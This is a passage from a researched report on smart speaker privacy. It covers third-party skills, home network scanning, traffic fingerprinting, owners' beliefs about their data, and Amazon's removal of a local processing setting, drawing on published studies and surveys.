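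They then looked for developers who exploited this by choosing names that sounded like those of other skills. They found 85 suspicious pairs but no sign of systematic abuse. Some pairs came from the same developer, probably to improve the chance that Alexa would open one of them. Amazon may also have removed the worst cases before the researchers looked.

Young and colleagues ran a much larger test, covering 54,055 Alexa skills and 5,583 Google Assistant apps. Their software held conversations with the skills and apps and checked the results against 52 of the companies' rules. They found that 6,079 of the Alexa skills (11%) and 175 of the Google apps (3%) broke at least one rule. The 11% is not the share of skills that improperly collected personal data, because the rules also cover matters such as unsuitable content.

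*Analyzing Ad Prevalence, Characteristics, and Compliance in Alexa Skills* (2025) found advertisements or promotional content in 13.6% of 45,477 skills. A language model flagged about 29% of the advertisements as possible breaches of Amazon's rules. The model makes mistakes, so the 29% is an estimate, but it suggests that Amazon's checks still miss many breaches.

### What Amazon and Google have changed

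Edu and colleagues began reporting their findings to Amazon and skill makers in August 2020. By publication, 137 of the reported skills were no longer available and another 13 had adequate privacy policies. This helped with individual skills but didn't stop new ones from asking the same questions aloud.

Google went much further and closed its platform for third-party voice apps in June 2023. It presented the decision as a move towards Android apps, not as a privacy measure, but the closure removed the apps that could ask people questions through a Nest speaker. People can still link their Google accounts to light bulbs, music services and other products, so other companies can receive data from homes that use Google's assistant.

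Amazon has kept skills on Alexa+ and added other ways to reach outside companies. When it announced Alexa+ in February 2025, it described direct connections to services such as Uber and OpenTable. It also said the assistant would be able to use some websites for customers, for example to arrange an oven repair. The assistant selects which company to contact and what information to send.

Alexa+ makes the old distinction between data that skills get through permissions and data they ask for aloud less useful. A restaurant booking needs a name, a time and perhaps a phone number. Alexa+ may already have these from the account or an earlier conversation, in which case the restaurant service wouldn't need to ask for them. No outside team seems to have measured what companies receive this way.

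### What phone apps can learn from the home network

A speaker also reveals information over the home Wi-Fi network. When someone uses a music app to play a song on a speaker, the phone looks for available speakers by sending a message to every device on the network. Those that can play music reply with details such as a name, a model and an identification number. Any other app that can send the same message may receive the same replies. The tracking code that many developers build into their apps may receive them too, because it has the app's permissions.

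Girish, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *In the Room Where It Happens*, studied these exchanges in a laboratory furnished like a studio flat, with 93 devices, including 28 voice assistant devices. They also ran 2,335 Android apps on a phone they had modified to show what each app collected and where it sent the data.

Google's and Apple's speakers revealed the device names their owners had chosen, which can include a person's name, as in the paper's example, "Jane Doe's Kitchen Homepod". TP-Link's smart plugs and bulbs revealed their latitude and longitude without encryption. Many devices revealed a MAC address, a hardware number that normally stays the same for as long as someone owns the device.

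Amazon's Echo speakers also collected information. They searched the whole network every day and contacted most of the other devices individually, and all of those devices replied. Amazon's Alexa phone app uploaded the MAC address of a smart plug that nobody had set up to work with Alexa. Girish and colleagues found no mention of home network scanning in Amazon's privacy policy.

About 9% of the phone apps searched the network for devices. Most had an obvious reason, such as controlling a lamp or sending a video to a television. But 36 apps uploaded the name of the Wi-Fi network and 28 uploaded the router's MAC address. A company that has the MAC address can often look up the home's location to within a street, because routers rarely move and online databases list where they are.

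Android apps normally need a particular permission to read the router's details. Several apps from one developer collected those details without that permission and sent them to MyTracker, a Russian analytics service.

Some app developers may not know what the tracking code in their apps collects. In a game called Lucky Time, code from another company sent a message to every possible address on the home network to find out which devices would respond. In an older version of CNN's app, an analytics tool called AppDynamics collected a list of devices with screens and the name of the Wi-Fi network. CNN later removed the feature for playing video on a television, which ended the collection of device details. Lucky Time is no longer in Google's app store.

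Girish and colleagues observed these transfers, but not what the recipients did with the data. They suggest it could be used for advertising, tracking and surveillance, but don't show that any company used it to track a particular household.

The team tested whether this was possible by analysing replies from 12,669 devices in 3,860 homes, whose owners had volunteered to share network data. They looked for names, MAC addresses and UUIDs (long identification numbers that software assigns to a device).

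| What devices in the home revealed | Homes | Share that this made unique in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| UUID | 2,814 | 94.2% |
| MAC address | 572 | 94.4% |
| UUID and MAC address | 1,182 | 95.6% |
| Name | 2 | 50.0% |
| Name and UUID | 22 | 81.8% |
| Name, UUID and MAC address | 2 | 100% |

A company that saw these numbers could therefore tell nearly all of the homes apart. It could recognise a home months later only if the numbers stayed the same, which can't be confirmed from this study because half of the homes supplied less than an hour of data. MAC addresses usually don't change, but some UUIDs might. People's names, as in "Jane Doe's Kitchen Homepod", were rare, appearing in no more than 26 homes. The numbers are a more serious concern because they are so common and nobody notices them.

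David Choffnes, who worked on both this study and the profiling experiments, claimed more broadly in NYU's *New research reveals alarming privacy and security threats in Smart Homes* (2023) that smart devices let "nearly any company" learn what devices are in a home, where the home is and when people are there. The study directly supports the first two points, since apps uploaded device details and router addresses. The third is a reasonable inference, because Google's speakers searched the network every 20 seconds, often enough to notice phones arriving and leaving. However, the researchers didn't observe anyone using the searches for that purpose.

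Apple makes iPhone apps ask the user before they search the local network. Android 13 had no such requirement, and Girish and colleagues built an app for it that found nearby devices without asking. Google began testing a similar permission in Android 16 in 2025. Owners can control only their own phones, though, and an app on a visitor's phone can search the network as soon as the visitor joins the Wi-Fi.

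### What a broadband company can infer from encrypted traffic

A home's internet provider can't decrypt what a speaker sends, but it can see how much data passes, when, and to which endpoint. The idle-traffic test by Dubois and colleagues suggests that this information is enough to tell roughly when someone uses an Echo Dot, but not a HomePod.

Working out what somebody said is much harder, but researchers have had some success in the laboratory. Kennedy, Li and colleagues (2019), in *I Can Hear Your Alexa*, used an Echo's encrypted traffic to identify the right command about 34% of the time. Wang, Kennedy and colleagues (2020), in *Fingerprinting Encrypted Voice Traffic on Smart Speakers with Deep Learning*, raised this to about 93%. There were 100 possible commands, so random guessing would have been right 1% of the time.

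The method worked largely because the older Alexa gave much the same answer to the same question each time. A weather forecast is longer than "OK", so sending it takes more encrypted data. Wang and colleagues trained software on many examples of each command, then used it to match new traffic to the closest pattern. The method still worked when they used only the data coming back from Amazon, so a user couldn't defeat it by speaking differently.

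The 93% figure doesn't apply to an ordinary home. The software had to choose from a list of 100 commands it had already learned, whereas a family can say anything. A broadband company also sees traffic from all the household's devices mixed together, although the addresses the traffic goes to would help it pick out the smart speaker's. Alexa+ varies its wording more than the older Alexa did, which should make its answers harder to recognise, but this needs testing.

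Amazon could make the attack less accurate by adding meaningless data to each answer to disguise its length. When Wang and colleagues tested this kind of defence, accuracy on the Echo fell to about 32%. No broadband company is publicly known to have identified customers' voice commands this way, and a company could learn more about its customers' interests, with less effort, from the websites they visit.

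## What do owners think happens to their data?

Most owners know that a smart speaker sends their requests to the company behind it, but many are wrong about how long the company keeps them and which other companies receive them. In YouGov's *Even fewer are aware of how they personally can interact with their data*, a UK survey published soon after the news that staff listened to recordings, 63% of owners correctly said where their commands go. Another 12% thought the speaker didn't keep commands after carrying them out, and 7% thought it stored them itself. The rest gave some other wrong answer or didn't know.

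Survey results vary much more on whether people are worried. The UK consumer organisation Which? reported in a podcast that 76% of respondents were concerned about their privacy with smart speakers. But in *Privacy Attitudes of Smart Speaker Users* (Malkin, Deatrick and colleagues, 2019), only 28.3% of US owners said they had ever had privacy concerns about their own speaker. Asking only owners leaves out anyone who was too worried to buy one. It is also easier to be concerned about smart speakers in general than about your own.

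Surveys also tend to mix up what people predict, what they find acceptable and what they worry about. An owner may correctly predict that Amazon uses shopping requests to choose advertisements, object to this, and still not worry much about it. Only the prediction can be checked for accuracy by measuring what happens to the data.

### Why people accept some uses of a request and not others

Contextual integrity, a theory developed by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, is a common way to think about what is acceptable. It holds that a flow of information respects privacy if it fits the norms of the setting the information came from. *Privacy and smart speakers* (Lutz and Newlands, 2021) lists five features that describe a flow: the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the terms on which it is shared.

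Suppose a mother asks Alexa how to get rid of her son's head lice. She is the sender, Amazon is the recipient, and the information is about her son's health. She shares it to get an answer, which most people would find unremarkable. If Amazon passes the request to a pharmacy chain's skill, the recipient has changed. If Amazon uses it to choose shampoo advertisements, or keeps it for years, the recipient is the same but the terms aren't the ones she had in mind. These changes matter even if she has already told every parent in his class, because the concern has little to do with secrecy.

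The theory is harder to apply to a new device, because people haven't settled on norms for it. Asking Alexa a question is a bit like searching the web, asking a shop assistant or talking in your own kitchen, and each has different norms. Researchers therefore usually ask people what they find acceptable. Lutz and Newlands describe a 2018 test of 3,840 possible data flows from smart home devices, in which the average respondent found it generally unacceptable for data to leave the home unless the owner had specifically agreed.

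Tabassum, Kosiński and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating Users' Preferences and Expectations for Always-Listening Voice Assistants*, asked about a device that didn't exist yet. They played 178 people in the US a real conversation of about two minutes, asked them to imagine being one of the speakers, and had them suggest how an always-listening assistant could help. Participants were more willing to share the conversation if they found the service useful and didn't find the conversation sensitive. Smart speaker owners were also more willing, so a survey of owners will probably overstate how willing people in general are to share.

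### What owners said about their own recordings

Malkin and colleagues had 116 owners of Amazon and Google speakers install a browser extension that fetched their saved recordings from the company. During the questionnaire, the extension played five of these at random, and the owners answered questions about each one. The researchers never heard the recordings. Because the owners were judging real requests from their own homes, their answers are more informative than opinions about recordings in general.

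Before hearing any recordings, participants said what they believed happened to the audio after a request. In February 2019, when most of them took the survey, both companies kept it indefinitely by default, and 48.3% knew this. Another 41.4% thought the company saved the audio only temporarily, 4.3% thought it saved nothing, and 6.0% weren't sure. More than half (56.0%) didn't know they could look up their past recordings online. One participant was "kind of shocked to hear my son's voice in the recording". Over 10% of the recordings were accidental, even after the extension had screened out those the companies already recognised as mistakes.

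Participants objected more to long storage than to storage itself. They found it acceptable for the company to keep 90.8% of the recordings for a week, but only 57.7% for a year. About a third were content for the company to keep their data indefinitely or until they deleted it. The others wanted a time limit, typically 28 days. But after hearing a particular recording, participants wanted to delete it only 25.7% of the time. When they didn't want to delete one, it was usually because they thought it was too dull to matter.

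The table shows the percentage of recordings for which owners found each possible use somewhat or completely unacceptable.

| What the company might do with the recording | Unacceptable |
|---|---|
| Have a computer program check its quality | 15.3% |
| Have an employee check its quality | 31.3% |
| Keep it for ever | 47.4% |
| Use it for the company's own promotional offers | 48.7% |
| Use it for functions provided by other companies | 49.7% |
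| Use it for other companies' promotional offers | 64.6% |

People objected more to uses of the same recordings that were further removed from answering the request or involved other companies, which is roughly what contextual integrity predicts. They were also more protective of recordings of children and guests than of recordings of themselves.

Malkin and colleagues overstate some of these results. They write that participants were "very clear" that using their data for advertising would be unacceptable, but participants rejected the use of slightly less than half of the recordings for the company's own offers. They also say in the introduction that participants found permanent storage unacceptable for "over half" of recordings, but their results give 47.4%.

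Few participants can have known that employees were already reviewing recordings, because Bloomberg didn't report it until two months later. Many presumably thought nobody was, since earlier research had found that a large fraction of users believed no human would have access to recordings from their home devices.

The researchers also asked how people would feel if the company used only the transcript for the same purposes, and the answers were almost identical. Most participants seemed to care about what the company does with a request rather than its format. Amazon's distinction between voice recordings and transaction data may therefore matter little to owners, although a transaction record isn't quite a transcript.

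### Who do people think they are talking to?

For half of the recordings, people objected to other companies using them to provide functions. Yet when someone uses another company's skill, that company normally receives the request, and many people don't realise this.

Major and colleagues surveyed 103 students at a US university and 134 people recruited online in the spring of 2019. Of these participants, 62.4% said yes when asked whether Amazon programs everything Alexa says. The question is slightly ambiguous because Amazon does supply the voice. Participants' answers about the videos they watched next are better evidence. In one video, a user tells a bedtime story skill that his name is Benji. The skill's maker receives the name, but 41.4% of participants thought only Amazon would know it.

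The researchers then explained what skills are and tested whether people could recognise one. Only 33.3% recognised that a skill that reads out baseball scores came from another company. Only 3.0% spotted a skill the researchers had built that pretended to set up parental controls. 88.6% believed a fake message about lost Wi-Fi, which told them to hold down a button that would have reset the speaker.

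Experience with Alexa didn't help much. Among the 41 participants who had owned an Alexa device for at least a year and used it several times a day, 56.1% thought only Amazon would know Benji's name, and 22.0% recognised the baseball skill.

Frequent users did better on another video, which showed someone adding a rubber ball to an Amazon shopping cart. The correct answer was that only Amazon would immediately know, and 65.9% of frequent users chose it, compared with 46.8% of all participants. Their result on the story may therefore not mean that they understand Alexa less well. They seem to have been more inclined to assume that everything was Amazon's, which was right for the cart and wrong for the story, perhaps because they talk to the same voice all day. The group of frequent users is small, though, and came entirely from the online sample, while the full group includes the students,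 so experience may not be the only difference.

*Privacy Cards for Surfacing Mental Models and Exploring Privacy Concerns* (2026) describes older adults who generally thought the speaker itself, not a company, received their words, and who sometimes saw it as a companion. In terms of contextual integrity, they were mistaken about the recipient. Someone willing to tell a companion about a fall might not want to tell Amazon or the maker of an exercise skill.

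Even people who know that a skill belongs to another company may underestimate how much that company can learn about them. Under the Alexa Terms of Use, a skill may receive a number that distinguishes one recognised voice in the household from another. The skill's maker can use this number to separate one family member's requests from everyone else's, even without knowing their name.

### Why many owners aren't worried

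Some of the best evidence on how owners reason comes from interviews. In *Alexa, Are You Listening?*, Lau, Zimmerman and Schaub (2018) interviewed 17 smart speaker users, who had first kept a diary of their use for a week, and 17 people who had considered buying one and decided against it. Eight of the non-users gave privacy as a main reason. Most of the users said they weren't concerned, and the researchers asked them why.

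Many users, and some non-users, argued that a company couldn't record everything because it would need too much storage. They were right that speakers don't upload everything, but the storage argument is weak, and measurements of what speakers send are much better evidence. At 16 kilobits per second, a typical rate for compressed speech, a year of non-stop audio from one speaker would take up about 63 gigabytes, which would fit on many phones. Storing that much for every customer would be expensive, but storing it for a few selected people would not, as Lau and colleagues point out.

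Users also said they trusted Amazon or Google, often because they had used the company's other products for years without trouble. They expected the company to protect its reputation, and they didn't expect it to share their data with third parties. One user was happy for Amazon to have the data but would worry if Amazon gave it to companies the user didn't know, as already happened to anyone who used skills.

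The other common argument was that nobody would be interested. *Feature Creep or Just Plain Creepy?* reports the same view from 11 focus groups with 65 university employees, both users and non-users. One man said Alexa would never hear him say anything that could embarrass him. This is a sensible response to worries about eavesdropping, but it's less convincing for profiling because advertisers can use dull requests. When Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues tested Alexa, adding an item to a shopping list reliably produced an advertising label.

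In the focus groups, users and non-users had similar levels of concern about privacy in general, but non-users were more concerned about voice assistants, averaging 3.32 out of 5 compared with 2.75 for users. A survey taken at a single time can't show whether people who worry less about assistants are more likely to buy one or whether owning one makes people worry less.

Some owners expected companies to collect a lot of data and had given up objecting. Of Lau and colleagues' 17 users, 11 said they had traded privacy for convenience or were willing to. One of them said, "I think the battle of privacy and convenience has been won by convenience." Another five users said they tried not to think about it. One said she was afraid to look into it because of how much companies might already know about her.

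These answers make it risky to treat continued use as approval. The user who wishes people still had privacy, but has concluded that they don't, may predict Amazon's behaviour quite accurately but hasn't said it is acceptable. If a company justifies a practice by saying customers expect it, resigned customers make the practice seem more acceptable to customers than it is.

### Which recipients people worry about

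Lutz and Newlands asked UK owners to rate their concern about seven possible sources of trouble from 1 (no concern) to 5 (very high concern). The table gives the average ratings for the sources of most and least concern among the 263 people who mainly used an Echo and the 73 who mainly used a Google speaker.

| Source of concern | Echo users | Google users |
|---|---|---|
| Developers of skills and other voice apps | 3.14 | 3.15 |
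| Contractors who review recordings | 3.14 | 2.93 |
| Other members of the household | 1.69 | 1.78 |

Echo users were most worried about a contractor listening to their private conversations. They rated this worry 3.44, where 3 meant "moderate concern", so even this fell short of alarm. The survey began in late October 2019, a few months after a run of news stories about contractors, and concern would probably have been lower a year earlier.

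These rankings don't match how likely each event is. A contractor will probably never hear a particular household's accidental recordings, but anyone with access to the account may be able to open the request history. People may worry less about their family because they trust them, because the family was in the room when they spoke, or because they haven't considered that family members could look at the history. In the survey by Malkin and colleagues, 71.6% believed nobody else in their household could access the recordings, though many of them said someone else had the speaker's app.

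*Privacy across the boundary* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the most recent large study of this kind, comes from China. It surveyed 412 adults, who didn't have to own a voice assistant, and interviewed 40 of them. Participants rated the risk of different data flows from 1 to 7. Data sent over the internet scored 4.89, compared with 4.59 for data that stayed on the device and 4.55 for data that stayed on the home network. Sharing data with the assistant's provider scored 4.66, and sharing it with third parties scored 4.85.

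Zhang and colleagues conclude that perceived risk rises sharply when data leaves the home or reaches a third party. The increases are statistically significant and appear for every type of service they tested, but at about a third and a fifth of a point, they are small on a seven-point scale. The kind of data could matter more. For online shopping, payment details scored 5.28 and personal preferences 4.69. People rated the risk at 4.59, above the middle of the scale, even when data never left the device. Perhaps they didn't believe it would stay there, or were rating the idea of having a microphone at home.

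The interviews show the difference between provider and third party more clearly than the ratings do. One participant compared sharing with third parties to hiring a bodyguard "who then invites strangers into your house". Others said they wouldn't know whom to hold responsible if something went wrong. Promises of anonymity did little to reassure them because they doubted an unknown company would keep its word.

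Taken with the British and American answers, this is fairly consistent evidence that people mind third parties having their data more than they mind the provider having it. The three surveys found this despite asking different questions in different countries, but they differ on how much people mind.

### When people expect the worst

Owners can also overestimate what a speaker does. *Many voice assistant users have 'trust issues' with their device, study claims* (Francis, 2018) reported on a poll of 1,000 UK adults who used a voice assistant at least once a week. Nearly half believed that technology was always listening to them. Whether they were wrong depends on whether they meant listening for the wake word or recording everything. A survey question only about "listening" can't distinguish between these beliefs.

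Young people in the focus groups for *Convenience vs. Control* (2026) made the same connection. One said that assistants are "always listening in order to be voice activated". This is correct, but the researchers interpret such remarks as a sign that people think listening for a wake word means recording continuously.

News headlines can add to the confusion. In March 2025, Popular Science's *Alexa is about to send everything you tell it to Amazon* reported that Amazon was ending the option to process requests on the speaker. The headline is accurate if "tell it" means a request, but a hurried reader could easily take it to mean every conversation in the room. Amazon apparently emailed news of the change only to customers who had turned on the setting that stopped their Echo from sending recordings. Most other Echo owners were already sending their requests to Amazon.

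Some people judge what happens to their data by the advertisements they see, which misleads them in both directions. The young people in the focus groups said they saw related advertisements after using a voice assistant and took them as evidence that companies had shared their conversations. Two users interviewed by Lau and colleagues said they hadn't yet noticed advertisements based on what they had told their speaker, and one took this as a sign that no algorithm was spying on him.

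Neither observation is strong evidence either way. People see hundreds of advertisements and remember the ones that match something they said. The Echo experiment by Iqbal and colleagues also suggested that targeting can be hard to see in the advertisements themselves, so owners could be targeted based on their Alexa requests and never notice.

Some beliefs have also become wrong because the companies changed their rules. The owners who told Malkin and colleagues in early 2019 that the companies kept their recordings indefinitely were right at the time. Google now keeps audio only with permission and Amazon offers automatic deletion, so owners who still believe this may be too pessimistic.

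### Common beliefs and what the evidence shows

The surveys in this table asked different people different questions, so the percentages show that a belief is fairly common but not which belief is most common.

| Belief | Who held it | What tests or company records show |
|---|---|---|
| The speaker sends everything it hears | Nearly half of weekly UK users in the poll Francis reported thought technology was always listening, which may or may not mean this | False for the devices tested in 2019 and 2020 |
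| The speaker records only commands | Many of Lau and colleagues' users | False. Speakers also record by accident |
| The speaker handles or stores commands itself | 7% of owners surveyed by YouGov thought it stored them | Mostly false. Echo and Nest requests go to the provider, though Siri handles some on the device |
| The company deletes recordings soon, or never saves them | 46% in Malkin and colleagues' survey | False by default in 2019. It now depends on the provider and the owner's settings |
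| The company keeps every recording for ever | 48% in the same survey | True by default in 2019. No longer true of all recordings |
| Only Amazon learns what someone tells a skill | 41% in Major and colleagues' survey | False. The skill's maker normally receives the interpreted request, and perhaps a transcript |
| Other companies learn at once what someone adds to an Amazon cart | About half in the same survey | Probably false, but outsiders can't see what Amazon's servers send |
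| A matching advertisement proves that the speaker shared a conversation | Young people in *Convenience vs. Control* | Doesn't follow. Alexa requests can influence advertisements, but so can much else |
| Requests are too boring for anyone to use | Users in Lau and colleagues' interviews and the US focus groups | False. Amazon draws product interests from ordinary shopping requests |

The belief about the Amazon cart is the hardest of these to test. Major and colleagues marked "only Amazon" as the correct answer because they assumed that Amazon's own features send data only to Amazon. That's a reasonable assumption about what happens at the moment of the request, but nobody outside the company has been able to confirm it. Participants who suspected wider sharing may have been less confused than their scores suggest.

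### Who answered these surveys

Most of the detailed evidence comes from small groups of American volunteers. In Malkin and colleagues' sample of 116 people, 48.3% knew about permanent storage. Even if the sample had been picked at random from all owners, the true share could easily be anywhere from 39% to 57%. But the researchers recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks, and required participants to install unfamiliar software. That requirement probably put off some of the people who care most about privacy.

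Other samples lean towards people who are educated and comfortable with technology. Lau and colleagues advertised for participants on a university campus and in the surrounding town. The US focus groups consisted of university staff, and about 80% of the participants in the Chinese survey had a bachelor's degree. Major and colleagues argue that the general public would know even less about skills than their participants did. This seems likely, and it means their percentages shouldn't be applied to all Alexa owners.

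*Ignorance is Bliss?*, a larger survey by Seymour and Such, measured trust and perceptions of privacy and security among 1,314 voice assistant users. That sample is large enough for a precise average, but an average level of trust doesn't show whether users know where their requests go. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 people chosen to represent all US adults, and asked whether they had smart home devices with AI features. A similar survey could reliably estimate how many owners know what happens to their recordings, if it asked them.

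There seem to be no published surveys of what people believe about Alexa+ or Gemini for Home. Older surveys can't replace them because some of the correct answers have changed, including when Alexa can start recording and what Amazon may share with a skill. The frequent users who already thought every skill was part of Alexa seem especially unlikely to notice these changes.

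## Do privacy settings and disclosure close the gap?

Most privacy settings providers now offer limit how long they keep a request or what they do with it afterwards. The most dependable way to stop a speaker from transmitting speech is to mute or unplug it, but then it can't respond to voice commands. Few people change the settings, and the little research on showing people where their data goes suggests that disclosure alone doesn't change much.

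### What each control stops

Suppose the person who put nappies on an Alexa shopping list doesn't want Amazon to know about the baby. Muting the Echo beforehand would have stopped the request from reaching Amazon. Deleting the request afterwards leaves the nappies on the list, and Amazon may also keep copies of data that it no longer links to the account.

Deletion also takes time, and until it finishes, Amazon may still use the data to shape Alexa's answers. A customer who has moved their account from one country's Amazon store to another has to delete the history for each store separately.

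| Control | What it stops | What continues |
|---|---|---|
| Echo's mute button | New audio from that speaker | Use of everything Amazon already holds |
| Deleting Alexa history, by hand or automatically | Storage of recordings and transcripts | Lists, orders, remembered preferences and skill makers' records |
| Alexa's "Don't save recordings" | Storage of audio after processing | Sending audio to Amazon, and storage of transcripts for 30 days |
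| Alexa's setting for Amazon's interest-based ads | Ads on Alexa that Amazon chooses by interest | Other ads, recommendations, and ads in Amazon Music and Fire TV |
| Alexa's ad setting for skill makers | Their permission to target ads or build advertising profiles | Delivery of the advertising ID |
| Turning off Google's Home History | Long-term storage and AI training | Sending requests to Google, and storage for up to 24 hours |
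| Turning off Google's ad personalisation | Ads based on requests to the older Assistant | Collection of those requests |
| Leaving "Improve Siri & Dictation" off | Apple's storage and review of audio | Storage of technical details and the text of searches |
| Turning off "Help Apple Improve Search" | Storage of the text of searches | Sending searches to Apple |

The advertising settings are the hardest to check from outside, because a label can disappear from a customer's file while the provider keeps using the data.

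Google offers "Turn off" and "Turn off and delete activity" as separate choices for Home History, so a customer can turn it off and still leave years of old requests in place.

Apple's default has become stricter this year. In February, Apple said it stored transcripts of Siri requests. In terms dated 26 October 2026, it says that by default it stores details such as the type of request and whether it succeeded, and keeps the words only for searches. However, "search" includes asking for an album, which must be one of the most common HomePod requests. Apple also stores the Siri searches of anyone who has opted in to "Improve Siri & Dictation", even if the search setting is off.

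Amazon's customers have to opt out of human review, while Google and Apple ask permission before letting reviewers hear audio. Reviewers at Amazon and Google may still see the text of requests after a customer refuses, although turning off Home History should leave Google's reviewers little to read.

According to Apple's *Turn Improve Siri & Dictation on or off*, a HomePod copies its audio review setting from the iPhone or iPad used to set it up. Someone who agreed to audio review on their phone years ago has therefore also agreed to it on the HomePod, and may not remember doing so.

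### Why few people use them

The available figures are old, from two surveys in 2019. In one, by Malkin and colleagues, only a quarter of owners said they had reviewed their recordings, and very few had ever deleted any. Carnegie Mellon's *Smart speakers & privacy choices* cites the other, by Ammari and colleagues, in which 26.8% of users didn't know they could delete their history and 11% had done so. Up to 62% may therefore have known but not deleted anything, so ignorance can't be the whole explanation. Many of the owners Malkin and colleagues surveyed thought their recordings were too dull to delete.

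The settings are also tedious to find. In February 2020, according to the Carnegie Mellon article, getting from a phone's home screen to the setting that stops a provider saving recordings took five steps for Siri, six for Google Assistant and seven for Alexa. Asking the speaker didn't help much, because Alexa only pointed to "settings in the Alexa app" and Google Assistant texted a link.

Apple's explanation of its setting was the hardest to read, at about a first-year university level, while Google's and Amazon's were at roughly a ninth-grade level. But Apple had the setting off by default, so a customer who never found or understood it was still protected. This was one expert's test of menus that have since changed, though the point about defaults still holds.

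Some people prefer physical controls. In *Unplug, Mute, Avoid* (2025), an interview study of smart speakers in Saudi homes, participants commonly muted the speaker, unplugged it or avoided sensitive topics near it. One complained that the privacy settings offered "too many choices". Another kept the speaker muted when not using it, which works but means walking over to it before each request. A third pressed mute when the speaker woke unexpectedly. By then some audio has usually gone to the provider, so muting only limits how much more is sent.

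Many people don't trust the mute button either, according to *Physically-intuitive Privacy and Security* (2026), because they can't see how it prevents recording. They cut the speaker's power instead and put up with the wait when it restarts. This is probably unnecessary on an Echo, because Amazon wired the button to cut power to the microphone, but users can't confirm that from the red light, which would look the same either way. One young participant in *Convenience vs. Control* went further, having their phone's microphone disconnected internally and using Bluetooth for calls.

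### The setting Amazon removed

Until 28 March 2025, some Echo owners could choose the setting "Do Not Send Voice Recordings". With it on, the speaker or another Echo in the house turned speech into text locally, so Amazon received the text but not the audio.

The blog post *Alexa Removing "Do Not Send Voice Recordings" Feature* quotes Amazon's help page, which listed the fourth-generation Echo, the Echo Show 10 and the Echo Show 15 as devices that could do the processing. Some other models, including third- to fifth-generation Echo Dots, could use the setting if they shared a network with one of those devices. News reports gave a shorter and slightly different list. For example, SecurityWeek's *Amazon Ends Little-Used Privacy Feature That Let Echo Users Opt Out* named the fourth-generation Echo Dot instead of the Echo. The setting was available only in the United States, on devices set to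 English.

Even with the setting on, Alexa sent audio to Amazon for calls, messages and announcements. Owners who turned it on also lost features such as live translation.

Amazon told people using the setting that it was expanding Alexa with generative AI features "that rely on the processing power of Amazon's secure cloud". Umar Iqbal, first author on the Echo advertising experiment, agreed in an article by his university, WashU, that these devices aren't powerful enough to run large AI models. This explains why Alexa+ needs the cloud, but not why someone who only wanted the older Alexa to set timers had to start sending audio, when their speaker could already set them without doing so.

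Amazon's other explanation may be closer to the truth. Spokesperson Lauren Raemhild said the company was focusing on the privacy tools "that our customers use most" (The Washington Times, 2025). Maintaining a second way of processing speech costs money, and Amazon said less than 0.03% of customers used this one.

In *Do You Hear What I Hear?*, Jackson (2025) took the decision as a sign that Amazon wanted more voice data to train its AI. That is possible, but these customers weren't a promising source, because Amazon automatically switched them to "Don't save recordings".

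Alexa customers who choose not to save recordings lose voice ID and the personalised answers that depend on it. Previously they could refuse storage and keep the personalisation, and The Conversation (2025) counted this option as a second privacy feature that Amazon had disabled. Automatic deletion can also disable voice ID later if it removes the recordings from which Alexa learned someone's voice.

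The 0.03% figure might mean that hardly anyone wanted the setting. Every other control described here also has low use, and most owners would probably rather have live translation than keep the audio of their requests at home.

But the figure might also mean that few people could find the setting or use it. Amazon didn't say whether its percentage was of all Alexa customers or only of those with a suitable device. If it was of all customers, and one in ten had a suitable device, then up to 0.3% of the people who could have used the setting did so. If only one in a hundred had a suitable device, the share would be up to 3%. Some people with a suitable device didn't know about the setting, including the blogger, who learned that their Echo Dot supported it only when Amazon announced its removal.

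Demand was probably low. Still, 0.03% is poor evidence of how low, because Amazon never offered most customers the choice.

### What happens when people see the traffic

If people ignore settings because they can't see what data leaves their home, showing them should make a difference. *Evaluating Smart Home Device Users' Responses to their (Un)Confirmed Privacy Expectations* (Khatun, Sheikh Rezaei et al., 2026) examined this in two studies of smart-home devices in general.

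For the field study, people installed IoT Inspector, a free program that lists which endpoints a home's devices contact, how often, and in which countries. They answered a short survey, spent at least five minutes reading the report on their own devices, then answered a second survey. They could also tick any communications they would want to block. Of the 152 people who completed the first survey, 35 completed the second.

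The experiment recruited 132 US adults through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each named the smart speaker, television or camera they used most, then saw what looked like a live report on its traffic. The researchers had invented the numbers and told participants so at the end. Every report showed the same amount of traffic to the manufacturer, but some showed 200 kilobytes of advertising traffic and the others showed about ten times as much.

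In both studies, "satisfaction" measures whether people think the benefits of their devices make up for the risks of giving away information, so someone could love their speaker and still score low.

| What the researchers tried to predict | Field study, 35 people | Experiment, 132 people |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Higher if the report confirmed people's expectations | Higher if the report confirmed people's trust; lower if they worried about data collection |
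| Intention to keep using the device | Higher with satisfaction | Higher with satisfaction and with confidence in using the device |
| Willingness to block traffic | Lower with satisfaction | Higher if people worried about data collection; no clear link with satisfaction |

The studies therefore have similar findings on who intends to keep a device but different findings on who wants to block its traffic. Khatun and colleagues suggest that people looking at their own devices may have considered what they would lose by blocking traffic, while people reading a one-off report online relied on their general worries. The people who joined a waiting list for a monitoring tool may also differ from a broader online sample.

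A simpler explanation is that the field study had no question about data collection. Its one question on privacy concern was whether the internet causes serious privacy problems, so it couldn't have shown the link found in the experiment.

In the field study, only 11 of the 35 people agreed beforehand, even slightly, that their devices kept their best interests in mind. Afterwards, 28 agreed that most of their expectations had been confirmed, but for some of them this presumably meant that the device had served them as badly as they expected. In the experiment, the researchers dropped the question about confirmed expectations from their final measure because it fitted badly with the others, which asked more directly whether the device had put the user first.

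The size of the field study's main result can't be right as printed either. Khatun and colleagues report the link between satisfaction and blocking as a standardised coefficient of -1.263, which would mean satisfaction explained more than all of the variation in blocking. They may have mislabelled the number, so the direction of the link is more reliable than its size.

Seeing ten times as much advertising traffic made no clear difference, on average, to people's satisfaction, their worries about data collection or their intention to keep the device. In a separate check, 30 people did notice that one report showed more advertising activity than the other. In written answers, 12 of the 65 people who saw the heavier traffic expressed distrust, compared with 7 of the 65 who saw the lighter traffic. One Echo owner had "no idea why my Echo would be transferring so much".

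Khatun and colleagues write that their reports damaged users' satisfaction, but their evidence does not fully support this. The field study measured satisfaction only after people saw the report, and neither study had a comparison group that saw no report. Both studies also measured intentions, without blocking anyone's traffic or checking a month later whether people who planned to keep their devices had done so. The results also cannot show whether speaker owners react differently from people with a smart television.

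### Labels, blocking and local assistants

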